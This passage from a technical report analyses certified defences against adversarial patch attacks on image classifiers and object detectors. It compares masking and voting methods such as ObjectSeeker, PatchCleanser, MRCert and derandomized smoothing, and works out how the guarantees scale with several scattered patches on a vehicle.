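Nobody has tested the full set of views. It could produce more false boxes on clean images, because many of the rectangles are thin slivers in which a detector might mistake a fragment of background for an object. Xiang and colleagues found that clean average precision fell by less than half a percentage point as k increased, but they tested only single cuts.

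### How much of the vehicle remains visible

The number of masks stops growing at four patches, but each additional patch can still shrink the clean rectangle left for the detector. For panels on a vehicle, the size of that rectangle limits the defense more than the number of masks does.

In layout A, where the panels are along the top and bottom edges of the vehicle, the largest clean rectangle is the 300 × 90 pixel band between the two rows, which covers 60% of the vehicle's box. In layout B, where the panels are nearer the middle, no clean rectangle covers more than 20% of the box. The panels cover only 12% of the box in either layout, but half-image masks can't leave the scattered clean areas around them visible at the same time.

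These percentages assume that the defender can cut anywhere, but in practice the cuts have to follow the grid. The table shows the largest clean part of the vehicle when the top-left corner of its box is 350 pixels from the left edge of the image and 200 pixels from the top.

| Layout | Cuts anywhere | k = 10 | k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | None | 53% |
| B | 20% | 13% | 20% |

With k = 10, the layout that leaves more of the vehicle clean has no usable view. Its clean band runs from 230 to 320 pixels below the top of the image, and the nearest horizontal lines are at 220, 275 and 330. Isolating the band takes two lines, but only the one at 275 falls inside it. The vertical gaps between the panels also contain only one vertical line each. Layout B does better because the strip above its upper row of panels needs only one line to isolate it, since the visible rectangle can extend from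 that line to the top of the image.

The result changes if the vehicle moves relative to the grid. With k = 30, the largest clean part is always between 40% and 53% of the box in layout A, and between 11% and 20% in layout B. The grid in the two-patch experiment is therefore too coarse for panels of this size.

In the standard test, a single 1% patch in the middle of this vehicle leaves at most 37% of its box in one piece. Layout A leaves more than that with k = 30, so a detector could plausibly pass the test for layout A. Layout B leaves much less. Masked boxes also have to reach a confidence of at least 0.8.

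An attacker who can rearrange the panels can do better than layout B. Suppose the panels form three staggered rows of two, starting 15, 60 and 105 pixels below the top of the vehicle's box. The panels start 40 and 150 pixels from the box's left edge in the first row, 70 and 200 in the second, and 120 and 230 in the third. The largest clean rectangle then covers only 16% of the box. A certificate for six panels anywhere on the vehicle would require the detector to recognise the vehicle from a piece no larger than this, for every such arrangement.

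The guarantee depends on which part of the vehicle is free of altered pixels, not on the number, size or shape of the elements. If the detector finds the vehicle in the clean band of layout A, the attacker could move the panels, add twenty more or cover the roof with netting, and the certificate would still hold as long as the band stayed clean.

### Checking every placement instead of a sample

Checking a sample of placements gives only an upper limit on certified recall, but half-image masks make it possible to cover every placement. Which masks hide a patch depends only on which grid lines the patch crosses. If a 55 × 55 patch moves by ten pixels and still crosses exactly the same lines, the same masks hide it and the result of the check does not change. All the placements can therefore be sorted into a small number of classes, with one check for each class. The published experiments did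 not group placements this way.

With k = 10, a patch no wider than the distance between neighbouring vertical lines either lies in one of the 11 strips between lines or crosses one of the 10 lines, which makes 21 possibilities. If the patch is also no taller than the distance between neighbouring horizontal lines, there are 21 possibilities vertically too, giving 21 × 21 = 441 classes. Two patches can be in different classes or in the same one, so there are 441 × 442 / 2 = 97,461 unordered pairs.

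To check an object, the defender runs the detector on the 530 views of the clean test image and records which views give an acceptable box. For each of the 97,461 pairs of patch positions, a program then looks for an acceptable view that neither patch touches. If every pair has one, the object is certified against two patches anywhere in the image. The program only compares grid positions, so it requires no further detector runs.

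This count depends on a few conditions:

- The patches are upright rectangles, or fit inside upright rectangles, no larger than the grid spacing in either direction. A square of 0.5% of the image meets this condition with k = 10 if the image is no more than about 1.65 times as wide as it is high. In the example image the patch is 55 pixels high and the horizontal lines are 55 pixels apart, so it just fits.
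- The detector always gives the same output for the same masked image, and the blanked-out pixels always have the same value.
- If R allows only some positions, such as those over the object, the program checks every class that contains at least one allowed position. For two patches it does the same with pairs of positions.

The method is the same for a larger patch, but the number of possibilities changes. A patch between one and two grid spacings wide crosses one or two lines, which gives at most 19 possibilities along that axis instead of 21.

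The complete check also requires less computation than the sample. In an image of 1,000 × 600 pixels, sampling one pair of positions in 2,500 still leaves more than 50 million pairs to check.

The classes also suggest that the published sample was more informative than its size implies. A patch does the most harm when it lies across the crossing of a vertical and a horizontal line, because it then touches four grid cells. Each crossing accounts for 54 × 54 = 2,916 positions of a 55 × 55 patch, and a sample of one in 50 would include about 58 of them. Xiang and colleagues are therefore unlikely to have missed many of the worst cases, at least among positions well inside the allowed area. The small number of images probably causes more error in the two-patch figures than the sampling does.

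If the attacker may use any position, only the crossing classes need checking. A patch that touches fewer cells can always move to a nearby crossing, where it touches the same cells and more. With k = 10 there are 100 crossings, which reduces the two-patch check to 5,050 pairs.

For six panels, the same shortcut reduces about 4 × 10³¹ pixel-level placements to about 1.6 billion combinations, which a computer can check one by one. With k = 30, which the panels need, the number rises to about 5 × 10¹⁴. The program would then need a more efficient search, such as looking directly for six positions that together touch every acceptable view. If no such positions exist, the object is certified.

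A complete check therefore looks feasible for six panels. It would be harder to get the detector to recognise the vehicle in enough separate small pieces for the check to succeed.

### Certified detectors since ObjectSeeker

No certified detector published from 2023 to October 2026 appears to report certified recall for more than one patch. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compared 11 defences in 2025, and ObjectSeeker and DetectorGuard were still the only certified ones.

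That benchmark did test both certified defences with two patches, but only against a known attack called T-SEA. With ObjectSeeker on the Faster R-CNN detector, average precision for people was 71.45% with one patch and 71.03% with two, compared with 43.67% and 41.04% without a defence. The benchmark has no figures for either defence with three patches.

The tiny drop from one patch to two looks much better than the fall in certified recall that Xiang and colleagues found, but T-SEA optimises its patches against the detector rather than against ObjectSeeker's masks, so a stronger attack may exist. PAD, a defence that tries to find and remove patches, did better in the same test, with 84.74% and 81.31%, but it has no proof of robustness. The benchmark also scores boxes by IoU, which penalises the partial boxes that ObjectSeeker tends to report under attack.

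Most recent certificates are for classifiers, including those of Lyu and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues and *MRCert*. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) comes closest to detection. It certifies models that list all the kinds of object in an image, treating each label as a separate yes-or-no question and applying an existing classifier certificate to each. On the VOC and COCO datasets it can guarantee that "car" stays on the list, but not where the car is or how many cars there are. Its tighter certification procedure works only if the attacker has a single patch.

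Byrd Victorica and colleagues also describe ViP, a certificate for image classifiers that covers two patches. Its masks consist of separate windows, so the area between the patches can stay visible. This avoids the main weakness of half-image masks, but the defender must know the patch size, and ViP does not output bounding boxes.

Training on masked images could make ObjectSeeker more practical. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) trains a classifier entirely on such images. This changes neither inference nor certification, so the guarantee still holds. ObjectSeeker's proof also holds for any detector, and Xiang and colleagues used ordinary ones without special training. A detector trained on narrow bands and corners of vehicles might therefore recognise more of the small pieces that scattered panels leave uncovered.

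*ARES* (2025) reduces the running time in autonomous vehicles by normally using a fast detector and switching to a certifiably robust one only when it detects an attack. This raised the overall frame rate by up to 8.9 times. But the robust detector never runs if an attack goes undetected, so a certificate for the whole system would also have to cover the attack detection.

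## How the number of masks and checks grows

The number of half-image masks stops growing at four patches, but these masks hide most of a vehicle with scattered panels. Masks only slightly larger than one panel would leave much more visible, including the clean areas between panels, but the number of ways to combine them grows with every extra patch. *PatchCleanser* uses masks of this kind to certify image classifiers, and its proof shows how many combinations a defender has to check.

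### A mask for every position

The defender needs a covering mask set, in which at least one mask hides the whole patch wherever the patch lies. Placing a mask at every possible position would work, but a 224 × 224 image has about 40,000 positions for a 24 × 24 mask. *PatchCleanser* therefore spaces the masks out and makes each one larger than the patch.

Along one axis, let p be the width of the patch and s the distance between the starts of neighbouring masks. The smallest mask width that leaves no gap is

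m = p + s − 1.

The first mask covers pixels 0 to m − 1, and the second starts at pixel s. A patch that starts at pixel s − 1 or earlier ends at pixel m − 1 or earlier, so the first mask hides it. If the patch starts at pixel s or later, the second mask or a later one hides it.

The default is six masks per axis, or 36 in total. For a 32 × 32 patch (about 2% of the image), the masks start 33 pixels apart and are 64 pixels wide. Each mask therefore has four times the area of the patch and covers 8% of the image.

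### Double masking

One of the 36 masked images contains no altered pixels, but the defender doesn't know which one, and the attacker may control the labels of the other 35. *PatchCleanser* finds the right label in two rounds.

In the first round, the classifier labels all 36 masked images. If the labels all agree, the defence returns that label. Otherwise, for each mask that gives a label other than the most common one, it keeps that mask in place and adds each of the 36 masks in turn. If all 36 results match the minority label, the defence returns it. If no minority label passes this second round, the defence returns the most common label from the first.

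The certificate requires two-mask correctness, which means that the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. A pair may consist of the same mask twice, so the condition also covers single masks. The defence then can't return a wrong label in any of the three possible cases:

- If all the labels agree in the first round, they are correct, because one of the masks hides the patch and gives the correct label.
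- If a minority label passes the second round, one of the second masks hid the patch and gave the correct label. All 36 results are the same, so the minority label is correct.
- Suppose no minority label passes and the most common label is wrong. The mask that hides the patch must have given a minority label. The second round then added masks to an image without altered pixels, so all 36 results were correct and this label would have passed.

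To certify a test image, the defender checks the 36 single masks and the 630 pairs of different masks, which makes 666 masked images.

### Why K patches need 2K masks

One mask may not hide several patches, so *PatchCleanser* replaces each mask with a combination of K masks. The first round uses every such combination, and at least one of them hides all the patches. The second round adds another K masks, so the certificate must cover every combination of 2K masks. The rest of the proof stays the same.

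The table gives the number of combinations for 36 base masks. Order doesn't matter, and the same mask can appear more than once because one mask may hide several patches. The counts and times are calculations, not published results. The times assume 16.7 milliseconds per masked image, the published time for one run of the undefended classifier, a Vision Transformer (ViT), on an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card.

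| K | Masked images in the first round | Time | Masked images for the certificate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 0.6 seconds | 666 | 11 seconds |
| 2 | 666 | 11 seconds | 82,251 | 23 minutes |
| 3 | 8,436 | 2.3 minutes | 4,496,388 | 21 hours |
| 6 | 4,496,388 | 21 hours | about 5.2 × 10¹⁰ | 28 years |

The defender certifies test images before deployment and can stop at the first wrong label, so 23 minutes per image is bearable for a small test set. But after deployment, the first round runs on every image. With six patches, that round would take 21 hours per image, even if all the labels agreed and no second round was needed.

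Using fewer base masks saves time but makes each mask larger. With four masks instead of 36, *PatchCleanser* takes 78.8 milliseconds per image instead of 672.4, while certified accuracy on ImageNet against one 2% patch falls from 62.2% to 44.3%. Four masks can't work against two patches, because each mask is 128 pixels wide and together they cover the whole 224-pixel image, so one of the combinations in the certificate is a blank image.

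The default mask set has a similar problem when there are more patches. Nine of its 64-pixel masks can fit in the image without overlapping, and together they blank out 73% of it. A certificate for six patches of this size would require the model to predict the correct label under every combination of twelve masks.

### How much accuracy the second patch costs

The table adds ImageNette to the two-patch results of *PatchCleanser* given earlier. ImageNette is a subset of ImageNet with ten classes that are easy to tell apart.

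| Dataset | One 2% patch | Two 1% patches | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | 95.6% | 89.2% | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.2% | 76.6% | 14.6 |
| ImageNet | 63.2% | 45.8% | 17.4 |

Accuracy on clean images barely changes. It falls from 99.2% to 98.8% on ImageNette and from 99.0% to 98.6% on CIFAR-10.

A faster computer wouldn't reduce the drop in certified accuracy, because the classifier would still have to recognise images with four masks instead of two. With 36 base masks, the four masks for 1% patches would hide up to 25% of the image, while the two masks for a 2% patch hide up to 16%. The paper doesn't give the number of base masks for the two-patch test. If it was below 36, the masks were larger, which caused some of the drop.

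Training can recover some of this accuracy. *PatchCleanser* trains its classifiers on images with two random 128 × 128 squares blanked out. For a ResNet classifier on CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy against one 2.4% patch from 39.4% to 78.8%. For the ViT on ImageNet, certified accuracy against a 2% patch rose only from 59.4% to 62.1%.

These figures are probably too optimistic for vehicles in a large scene. The defence certifies large objects more often than small ones because a mask can hide a small object completely. The example vehicle's box takes up only 7.5% of its image.

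### Cheaper ways to choose a label

The second round can take a lot of computation under attack. If most masks give minority labels, double masking may have to run almost every pair, or 1,296 masked images for a single patch. The appendix of *PatchCleanser* describes an alternative, called challenger masking, that avoids this. It takes two masks that give different labels, applies both together, and discards the mask whose label doesn't match the result. It repeats this until only one label is left.

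If two-mask correctness holds, a mask that hides the patch never loses such a contest, because adding a second mask to a clean image still gives the correct label. Each contest eliminates one mask, so the second round needs fewer than 36 extra images. For two patches, the worst case would be fewer than 1,332 images, which is twice the number in the first round. Certified accuracy stays the same, and clean accuracy falls slightly. However, the defence still has to run every combination of K masks in the first round, and the certificate needs every combination of 2K masks.

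Lyu and colleagues claim a larger improvement with CertMask, which uses only one round. It arranges the masks so that every possible patch lies entirely under at least k of them. If the labels disagree and one label appears exactly k times, CertMask returns that label. Otherwise, it returns the most common one. They report that CertMask with k = 6 achieves a certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet against one 2% patch, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser.

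CertMask's running time grows linearly with the number of masks, but it uses many more masks than double masking does. For this test, its formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks, so it needs nearly as many images as double masking does in its worst case.

More seriously, the proof doesn't cover the choice of label. The four theorems of Lyu and colleagues deal with where the masks go and how many are necessary, but the rule for choosing the label can fail. Suppose the classifier gives the correct label under six masks that hide the patch completely and under a seventh that hides most of it. If it gives the attacker's label on the other 1,169 images, no label appears exactly six times, so CertMask returns the attacker's label. This can happen even if the classifier labels every masked clean image correctly, so the 75.5% shouldn't count as a proven recovery guarantee.

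CertMask doesn't solve the problem of scattered patches either. The number k is how many masks cover one patch, not how many patches the attacker has. Lyu and colleagues extend their guarantee to several patches only if the patches all fit within the region a mask covers. This again reduces the elements to one enclosing rectangle, which for layout A is the vehicle's whole box.

### An alarm needs only K masks

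An alert-only guarantee doesn't require the defence to work out which label is correct. A simple version raises an alarm if any masked image gets a different label from the unmasked image. The defender certifies a clean image if the classifier labels it correctly under each mask on its own. If a patch changes the label of the unmasked image, the image with the patch masked still gets the correct label, and the difference triggers the alarm.

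With K patches, the same argument requires checking every combination of K masks instead of every combination of 2K masks. With 36 base masks, this reduces the number of checks from 82,251 to 666 for two patches, and from 5.2 × 10¹⁰ to about 4.5 million for six.

The weaker guarantee can also cover more images, but with lower clean accuracy. *PatchCleanser* ran an alert-only defence called Minority Reports with the same masks, and Minority Reports certified up to 74.3% of ImageNet images against a 2% patch. At a clean accuracy of about 84%, Minority Reports and PatchCleanser's own defence both certified around 60%.

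The simple check can't certify an image if even one mask leads to a wrong label. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a 50 km/h speed limit sign that the classifier reads as 100 km/h in some masked copies. If an attacker places a patch under one of those masks, the classifier may read the unmasked image and every masked copy as 100 km/h, so the labels all agree and the check raises no alarm.

The HiCert method also uses the classifier's confidence. It certifies an image if every masked copy with a wrong label has a confidence below a threshold τ. In use, it raises an alarm if any masked copy has a different label from the unmasked image, or the same label with a confidence below τ.

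Suppose a patch makes the classifier read an unmasked 50 km/h sign as 100 km/h. One of the masks hides the patch, so that masked copy is the same as it would be without the patch. If the classifier labels the copy 50 km/h, the difference between the two labels triggers an alarm. If it labels the copy wrongly, its confidence is below τ, which also triggers an alarm, whether or not the two labels match.

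Zhou and colleagues report that on ImageNet with a 2% patch, the gap between clean and certified accuracy was 0.1 percentage points with HiCert and 9.1 with ViP. Raising the threshold τ can increase certified accuracy, but it also causes more false alarms because clean images can have masked copies with low confidence too. At τ = 1, HiCert would certify every image but also raise an alarm on each one.

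HiCert assumes one square patch. But its proof uses only the fact that some mask hides every altered pixel, so the proof should also hold for K patches if each single mask is replaced by a combination of K masks.

### Images that already carry a patch

The certificates described so far apply to clean test images with known labels. *MRCert* can also certify a classifier's label for an image received in deployment, if that image is clean or differs from a clean image by one patch.

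The method considers every image that one more patch could produce from the image it receives. One of these is the clean original, because a patch could restore the pixels that the attacker changed. If the defence would return the same label for all these images, it must also return that label for the clean original.

PatchCleanser's check can't certify an image on which a patch has fooled the classifier. The mask that hides the patch restores the correct label, so at least one masked image gets a different label from the unmasked one. The proof also has to allow for a second patch on an image that already has one, which requires more masks.

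*MRCert* first applies every pair of masks. If all the resulting labels match the unmasked image's label, it returns that label, and certifies it if the labels also match under every combination of three masks. If any pair gives a different label, it looks for a single mask whose label stays the same when any two more masks are added. It returns that label, and certifies it if, for at least one such mask, the label also stays the same when any three more are added, making four in total. If no single mask passes, it treats the image as having two or more patches and returns its best guess without a certificate.

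A clean image and all its one-patch versions are certified only if the classifier is correct on the clean image under every combination of four masks. PatchCleanser has the same condition for two patches. With 36 base masks, there are 82,251 combinations.

*MRCert* was tested on 500 ImageNet images, each attacked with a 16 × 16 patch covering 0.5% of the image. The undefended classifier gave the wrong label for 85.4% of them. Of these, MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for 35.1%. PatchCURE, a more efficient masking defence that MRCert builds on, certified none. With 32 × 32 patches, MRCert's figure was 24.8%.

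These percentages depend on the attack, which targeted the classifier and did not account for how MRCert chooses a label. The four-mask condition gives a lower bound for any attack within the threat model. On the ImageNet validation set, 38.7% of images met it for 16 × 16 patches and 15.6% for 32 × 32. The 35.1% is lower than the 38.7% because it leaves out the easier images that the classifier still got right under attack.

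The four-mask condition also certifies images against two patches, so it can be roughly compared with PatchCleanser. *MRCert* certified 38.7% of ImageNet images against two patches of 0.5% each, while PatchCleanser certified 45.8% against two patches of 1% each, on a smaller sample. The different networks probably explain much of the gap. MRCert uses PatchCURE's network, which applies the masks to intermediate features instead of the image. Masking features made it possible to certify the whole validation set in 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image. But only one version of the network was usable, because in the others the masks for two patches would have covered every feature.

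*MRCert* outlines an extension to more patches in an appendix and leaves the formal proof to future work. The number of masks would rise quickly. If an image already has six panels and the attacker could add six more, it may differ from the clean original in twelve places. Certifying all such images would require the correct label under every combination of 24 masks, and with 36 base masks there are about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ combinations.

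### Why a hiding defence needs only K masks

The first K masks recover the correct label. The second K are needed only because a classifier has to return a single label, so it must tell the correct one apart from the attacker's. A defence against hiding attacks can avoid this choice by reporting the boxes from all the masked images, as ObjectSeeker does, because extra boxes from the attacker don't remove the vehicle from the output.

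A pooled certificate therefore needs combinations of only K masks. With 36 base masks and six panels, this reduces the number of checks by a factor of more than 11,000. An alarm wouldn't reduce that number further, because an alert-only guarantee also needs K masks.

The pooled certificate is also less demanding in that, for each placement of the panels, it needs only one combination of masks that hides them all and still lets the detector produce an acceptable box. PatchCleanser requires the correct label under every combination, even one that hides the whole object.

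The guarantee doesn't exclude false boxes. An attacker could add a box labelled "bus" on top of a car, or a pedestrian box on an empty road. An operator who needs exactly one correct label per object would again have to identify the reliable answer, as PatchCleanser does with its second K masks. MRCert's certificate also doesn't apply directly to pooled boxes, because it shows that a single returned label is correct, and a pooled output can contain boxes that the attacker created.

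### Small masks on the example vehicle

The mask size formula applies unchanged to detectors, so we can work out what small masks would do for the six panels. No paper has tested the following designs.

The default of 36 masks is much too coarse. In the example image of 1,000 × 600 pixels, each mask would have to be 191 × 125 pixels for the set to cover a 30 × 30 panel at any position, which is more than half the area of the vehicle's box. With the vehicle at the position used earlier, hiding all six panels takes the same four masks in both layouts, and together they cover the whole vehicle.

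Masks of 45 × 45 pixels, placed 16 pixels apart, would be small enough. Six of them leave at least 73% of the vehicle's box visible, whereas half-image masks leave at most 20% visible for layout B. But the image needs 2,196 of these masks, which gives about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ combinations of six. At 19 milliseconds per detector run, processing one image would take more than 90 million years.

Merging each row of panels into a 300 × 30 strip, as before, is a possible compromise for both layouts. A set of 252 masks, each 400 × 45 pixels, can cover such a strip anywhere in the image. Checking the 31,878 combinations of two masks takes about ten minutes per image at the same speed.

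Two of these masks leave at least 40% of the vehicle's box visible in horizontal bands, which is twice as much as half-image masks can leave for layout B. The guarantee would hold for any panels, stickers or net fragments inside two such strips, but not if the attacker moved one panel out of its row.

For this to work, the detector has to recognise a vehicle from separate bands and draw a box that mostly lies on it. It also has to avoid false detections in nearly 32,000 masked copies of every clean image, since a single confident mistake in any of them could add a false box to the output. The experiments with classifiers can't show whether a detector would meet either requirement.

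## Voting over partial views of the image

Ablation shows the model only a small part of the image at a time and blanks out the rest, whereas masking hides only a small part. A patch touches few of the ablated views, so a vote over all of them can outweigh the views that the attacker controls. The number of views depends on the image, not on the number of patches, so extra patches do not multiply it as they multiply the mask combinations. But each extra patch raises the majority that the correct label needs, and with scattered elements the required majority soon exceeds the total number of votes.

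### Votes from columns

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, turned this idea into a certificate for image classifiers. The defender keeps one vertical column of the image, s pixels wide, and replaces every other pixel with a null value that differs from all real colours. A network trained on such columns assigns the column a label, which counts as one vote. The column moves one pixel at a time and wraps round at the edge, so an image w pixels wide gives w votes. The classifier outputs the label with the most votes.

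Earlier smoothing methods drew their views at random and could only estimate the vote shares. With so few columns, the defender can classify all of them and count the votes exactly, which is why the method is called "derandomized smoothing". On CIFAR-10, exact counting alone raised certified accuracy by nearly 7 percentage points.

A patch m pixels wide touches every column that starts between s − 1 pixels before its left edge and its last pixel. That makes m + s − 1 columns. In each of them the attacker can at worst take a vote from the correct label and give it to a rival, which shrinks the lead by two. The correct label therefore keeps winning if its lead on the clean image is greater than

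2(m + s − 1).

A lead of exactly this size is enough if the tie-breaking rule favours the correct label. The formula doesn't depend on the patch's height, so the certificate also covers a strip that runs the full height of the image.

The table shows the trade-off in choosing s, using Levine and Feizi's results for a 5 × 5 patch on the 32 × 32 pixel images of CIFAR-10. The last column is this report's calculation for two patches, explained below.

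| Column width s | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Lead needed, one patch | Lead needed, two patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.6% | 50.9% | 10 of 32 | 20 of 32 |
| 4 | 84.0% | 58.1% | 16 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| 8 | 90.7% | 52.9% | 24 of 32 | Impossible |
| 11 | 92.3% | 45.1% | 30 of 32 | Impossible |

Wider columns are easier to classify, but a patch touches more of them. With the best width, the method certified 57.6% of the test images, compared with 30.3% for the earlier method of Chiang and colleagues. On ImageNet, it certified only 13.9% of images against a 42 × 42 patch, and clean accuracy was 44.6%.

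Levine and Feizi also let the network abstain when no label scores above a threshold. An abstention reduces the correct label's lead by one vote, whereas a wrong vote can reduce it by two. This matters when many views are nearly empty. Abstaining raised certified accuracy from 22.2% to 53.2% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on a black background, but made little difference on CIFAR-10.

### The lead that K patches require

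The published theorem is for one patch, but its proof only counts touched views, so it extends directly. K patches touch at most K(m + s − 1) columns, and the correct label needs a lead of

2K(m + s − 1).

The patches reach this maximum when no column touches two of them. Patches stacked one above the other touch the same columns, so together they affect no more columns than a single patch.

With s = 4, the best column width for one patch, the correct label needs all 32 votes on CIFAR-10 to be certified against two patches. Even then, the attacker can force a 16 to 16 tie, which the correct label wins only if the tie rule favours it. With s = 1, the required lead is 20 votes, so a defender who expects two patches should use narrower columns and accept lower clean accuracy.

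The formula also gives some multi-patch certificates without further computation. Two patches of width m touch as many columns as one patch of width 2m + s − 1, and the rule only compares the lead with that count. The ImageNet result used s = 25, so the 42-pixel patch touched 66 columns. Two 9-pixel patches touch 33 columns each, also 66 in total, so the same 13.9% of images are certified against two 9 × 9 patches anywhere. Likewise, the 50.9% for s = 1 on CIFAR-10 covers any five one-pixel-wide strips, adjacent or scattered.

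Suppose the image is already cropped to the example vehicle's box, so the classifier only has to name what the crop shows. The crop is 300 pixels wide and gives 300 votes. With s = 19, a width that recent papers use on 224-pixel images, each 30-pixel panel touches 48 columns.

| Panels in separate columns | Columns touched | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 96 of 300 |
| 2 | 96 | 192 of 300 |
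| 3 | 144 | 288 of 300 |
| 4 | 192 | 384, impossible |

Narrower columns don't make it possible to certify against all six panels. When the panels occupy separate columns, they alter 180 of the 300 pixel columns, so the attacker controls a majority of the votes even at s = 1.

Layouts A and B are easier because their panels stand in pairs, one above the other. Layout B touches 144 columns and needs a lead of 288. Layout A needs only 252, because its outer panels lie at opposite edges of the crop, which adjoin when the columns wrap round. These figures hold only while the panels stay aligned, and an attacker who staggers them can touch 288 columns. Rows do worse than columns, because the crop has only 150 rows and the panels of layout B touch 96 of them.

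The rule also somewhat overestimates the attacker, since it assumes that every touched column voted correctly before the attack. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tighter check for one patch, which goes through the patch's possible positions and counts only the votes the attacker can change. The attacker gains nothing from a column that already votes for the rival label, and a column that votes for a third label can shift the margin by only one vote instead of two.

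This tighter check extends to K patches without the sampling that weakened the two-patch tests of detectors. For each rival label, a program scores every column 0, 1 or 2 for the damage the attacker can do there, then finds the K positions with the highest total. Since the columns form a single line, it can work along them and keep only the best total so far for each number of patches. The search covers every placement and requires no further runs of the network.

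### Blocks instead of columns

A view can also be a square block of s × s pixels. A patch of m × m pixels then touches (m + s − 1)² of the w × h possible blocks. For a single patch, Levine and Feizi found columns slightly better. On CIFAR-10 the best blocks were 12 pixels wide and certified 56.1%, against 58.1% for the best columns. In both designs, a 5 × 5 patch touches exactly a quarter of the views.

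Blocks have a large advantage over columns when there are several patches, which single-patch tests can't show. A panel spoils every column that crosses it, including clean parts of the vehicle far from the panel, but only the blocks that touch it. The vehicle's crop contains 45,000 blocks of 19 × 19 pixels, counting those that wrap round the edges. Each panel touches 48² = 2,304 of them, so six panels touch at most 13,824 wherever they lie. The required lead is twice that, 27,648 votes, or 61% of the total. Certifying against six panels anywhere on the vehicle is thus possible in principle with blocks, but never with columns.

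It is hard to recognise a vehicle from a small block. A 19 × 19 block shows 0.8% of the crop, while a column of the same width shows 6.3%. On CIFAR-10, blocks of 5 × 5 pixels, or 2.4% of the image, gave a clean accuracy of only about 58%. Blocks from a larger picture contain more detail, so the vehicle classifier might do better than this suggests. Xiang and Mittal note that BagNet, a network whose features each depend on just 17 × 17 pixels, came close to the top-5 accuracy of AlexNet, an early deep image classifier. Still, a lead of 61% requires at least 61% of the blocks to vote correctly, including those that show only a piece of door or window.

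Classifying an image also takes longer with blocks than with columns. Levine and Feizi measured 0.17 seconds of GPU time per CIFAR-10 image with blocks and 0.006 seconds with columns.

### Splitting the same area into more pieces

Cutting a patch into smaller pieces makes the vote harder to win, even if the altered area stays the same. A rectangle of a × b pixels touches

ab + (s − 1)(a + b) + (s − 1)²

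blocks. The first term is the area of the patch, which splitting does not change in total. The second depends on the length of its edges and grows with every cut. The third adds a fixed amount for each piece.

The table applies this to the example's 5,400 altered pixels, which always cover 12% of the crop. It uses s = 19 and assumes the worst spacing for the defender.

| Pieces | Lead needed, columns | Blocks touched | Lead needed, blocks |
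|---|---|---|---|
| One 90 × 60 | 72% of votes | 8,424 | 37% of votes |
| Six 30 × 30 | Impossible | 13,824 | 61% of votes |
| Twenty-four 15 × 15 | Impossible | 26,136 | Impossible |

With twenty-four pieces, the altered area accounts for only about a fifth of the touched blocks. The rest start outside a piece and reach into it. Shreds of netting have long edges for their area, so they are among the worst cases for this method. With smaller blocks, fewer reach into a piece from outside, but each block shows even less of the vehicle.

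### Versions built on vision transformers

Most later voting defences replace the original network with a vision transformer, which divides the image into small squares and processes each one using information from all the others. Such networks lose less accuracy when most of the image is missing. Smoothed-ViT, which Salman and colleagues introduced in 2022, is the best known of these defences.

Zhou and colleagues report up-to-date results for plain column voting on ImageNet. With 19-pixel columns, clean accuracy was 70.3%, and certified accuracy was 46.1% against one patch covering 1% of the image and 41.0% against one covering 2%. Both certified figures are far higher than the original 13.9%, although that was for a larger patch. *PatchCleanser*, which uses masking, did much better against a 2% patch, with 62% certified accuracy and about 84% clean accuracy. *MRCert* describes the loss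 of clean accuracy as the main weakness of voting.

The transformer doesn't change the number of views that a patch touches. A 32 × 32 patch, which covers 2% of the image, touches 50 of the 224 columns. Two such patches require a lead of 200 votes, and three require 300, which is impossible with only 224 votes. Two 1% patches require a lead of 164 votes, or 73% of the total.

*MRCert* acknowledges that voting has one advantage over PatchCleanser's masks. Voting can certify an image that already carries a patch. If the winning label in the received image leads by more than 2(m + s − 1), the clean original must have the same winner, because the two images differ by only one patch. For this to work on every patched version of an image, the clean image needs twice that lead, the same as for two patches. The masks of *MRCert* likewise have to meet the condition for two patches.

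Zhou and colleagues also developed CostCert, which guarantees only that the true label stays among the k labels with the most votes. Suppose 17 views give 9 votes to "panda", 4 to "dog" and 4 to "cat", and a patch touches three of the panda views. Panda keeps 6 votes that the attacker can't change. Dog and cat would each need two more votes to tie with panda, but the attacker controls only three, so panda stays in the top two. Older methods compared the true label with each rival separately, which in effect let the attacker use the same three votes twice.

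This weaker guarantee holds against much larger attacks. A 96-pixel patch touches 114 of the 224 columns, too many to guarantee the winning label, but CostCert still certified between 29.9% and 57.3% of images for the top five or ten labels, depending on the dataset. The same argument should hold for several patches if the attacker's budget is the total number of columns they touch. On the vehicle crop, five panels in separate columns leave 60 clean columns. If all 60 vote correctly, the attacker needs 300 votes to push the right label out of the top five and has only 240. A list of five labels is useful for searching a product catalogue, but it is of little use to an operator who only needs to know whether there is a vehicle.

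Tests of voting defences against several patches are rare. Khanal, Faid and Narayan (2025) attacked their own defence, *Filtered-ViT*, with one to four patches on ImageNet. Its accuracy was 79.8% on clean images and 46.3% under four patches of 1% each. They write that the guarantees of Smoothed-ViT do not extend well to several patches, which agrees with the arithmetic above. However, the 46.3% is the accuracy under one known attack, not a certified accuracy.

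The patch placement in this test may also have been unusually easy to defend against. Khanal and colleagues put the patches in the corners of the image, so the two on each side share the same columns, and the left and right edges adjoin when columns wrap around. With 19-pixel columns, four 1% patches touch 64 views when placed in the corners, compared with 164 when placed in separate columns.

Filtered-ViT probably cannot be certified in its present form. Before the vote, it smooths the image by replacing each pixel with a weighted median of its surroundings, in windows of up to 7 × 7 pixels. This alone would enlarge each patch by at most three pixels on every side. But the weights can also depend on an attention map, which marks the parts of the image that are important to the network's output. If the network computes that map from the whole image, a patch can affect every view, and the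 proof no longer holds.

### DetectorGuard

The vehicle calculations assumed a crop, but a hiding attack prevents the detector from producing one. Xiang and Mittal avoided this problem in DetectorGuard by classifying every part of the image. The defence works in five steps:

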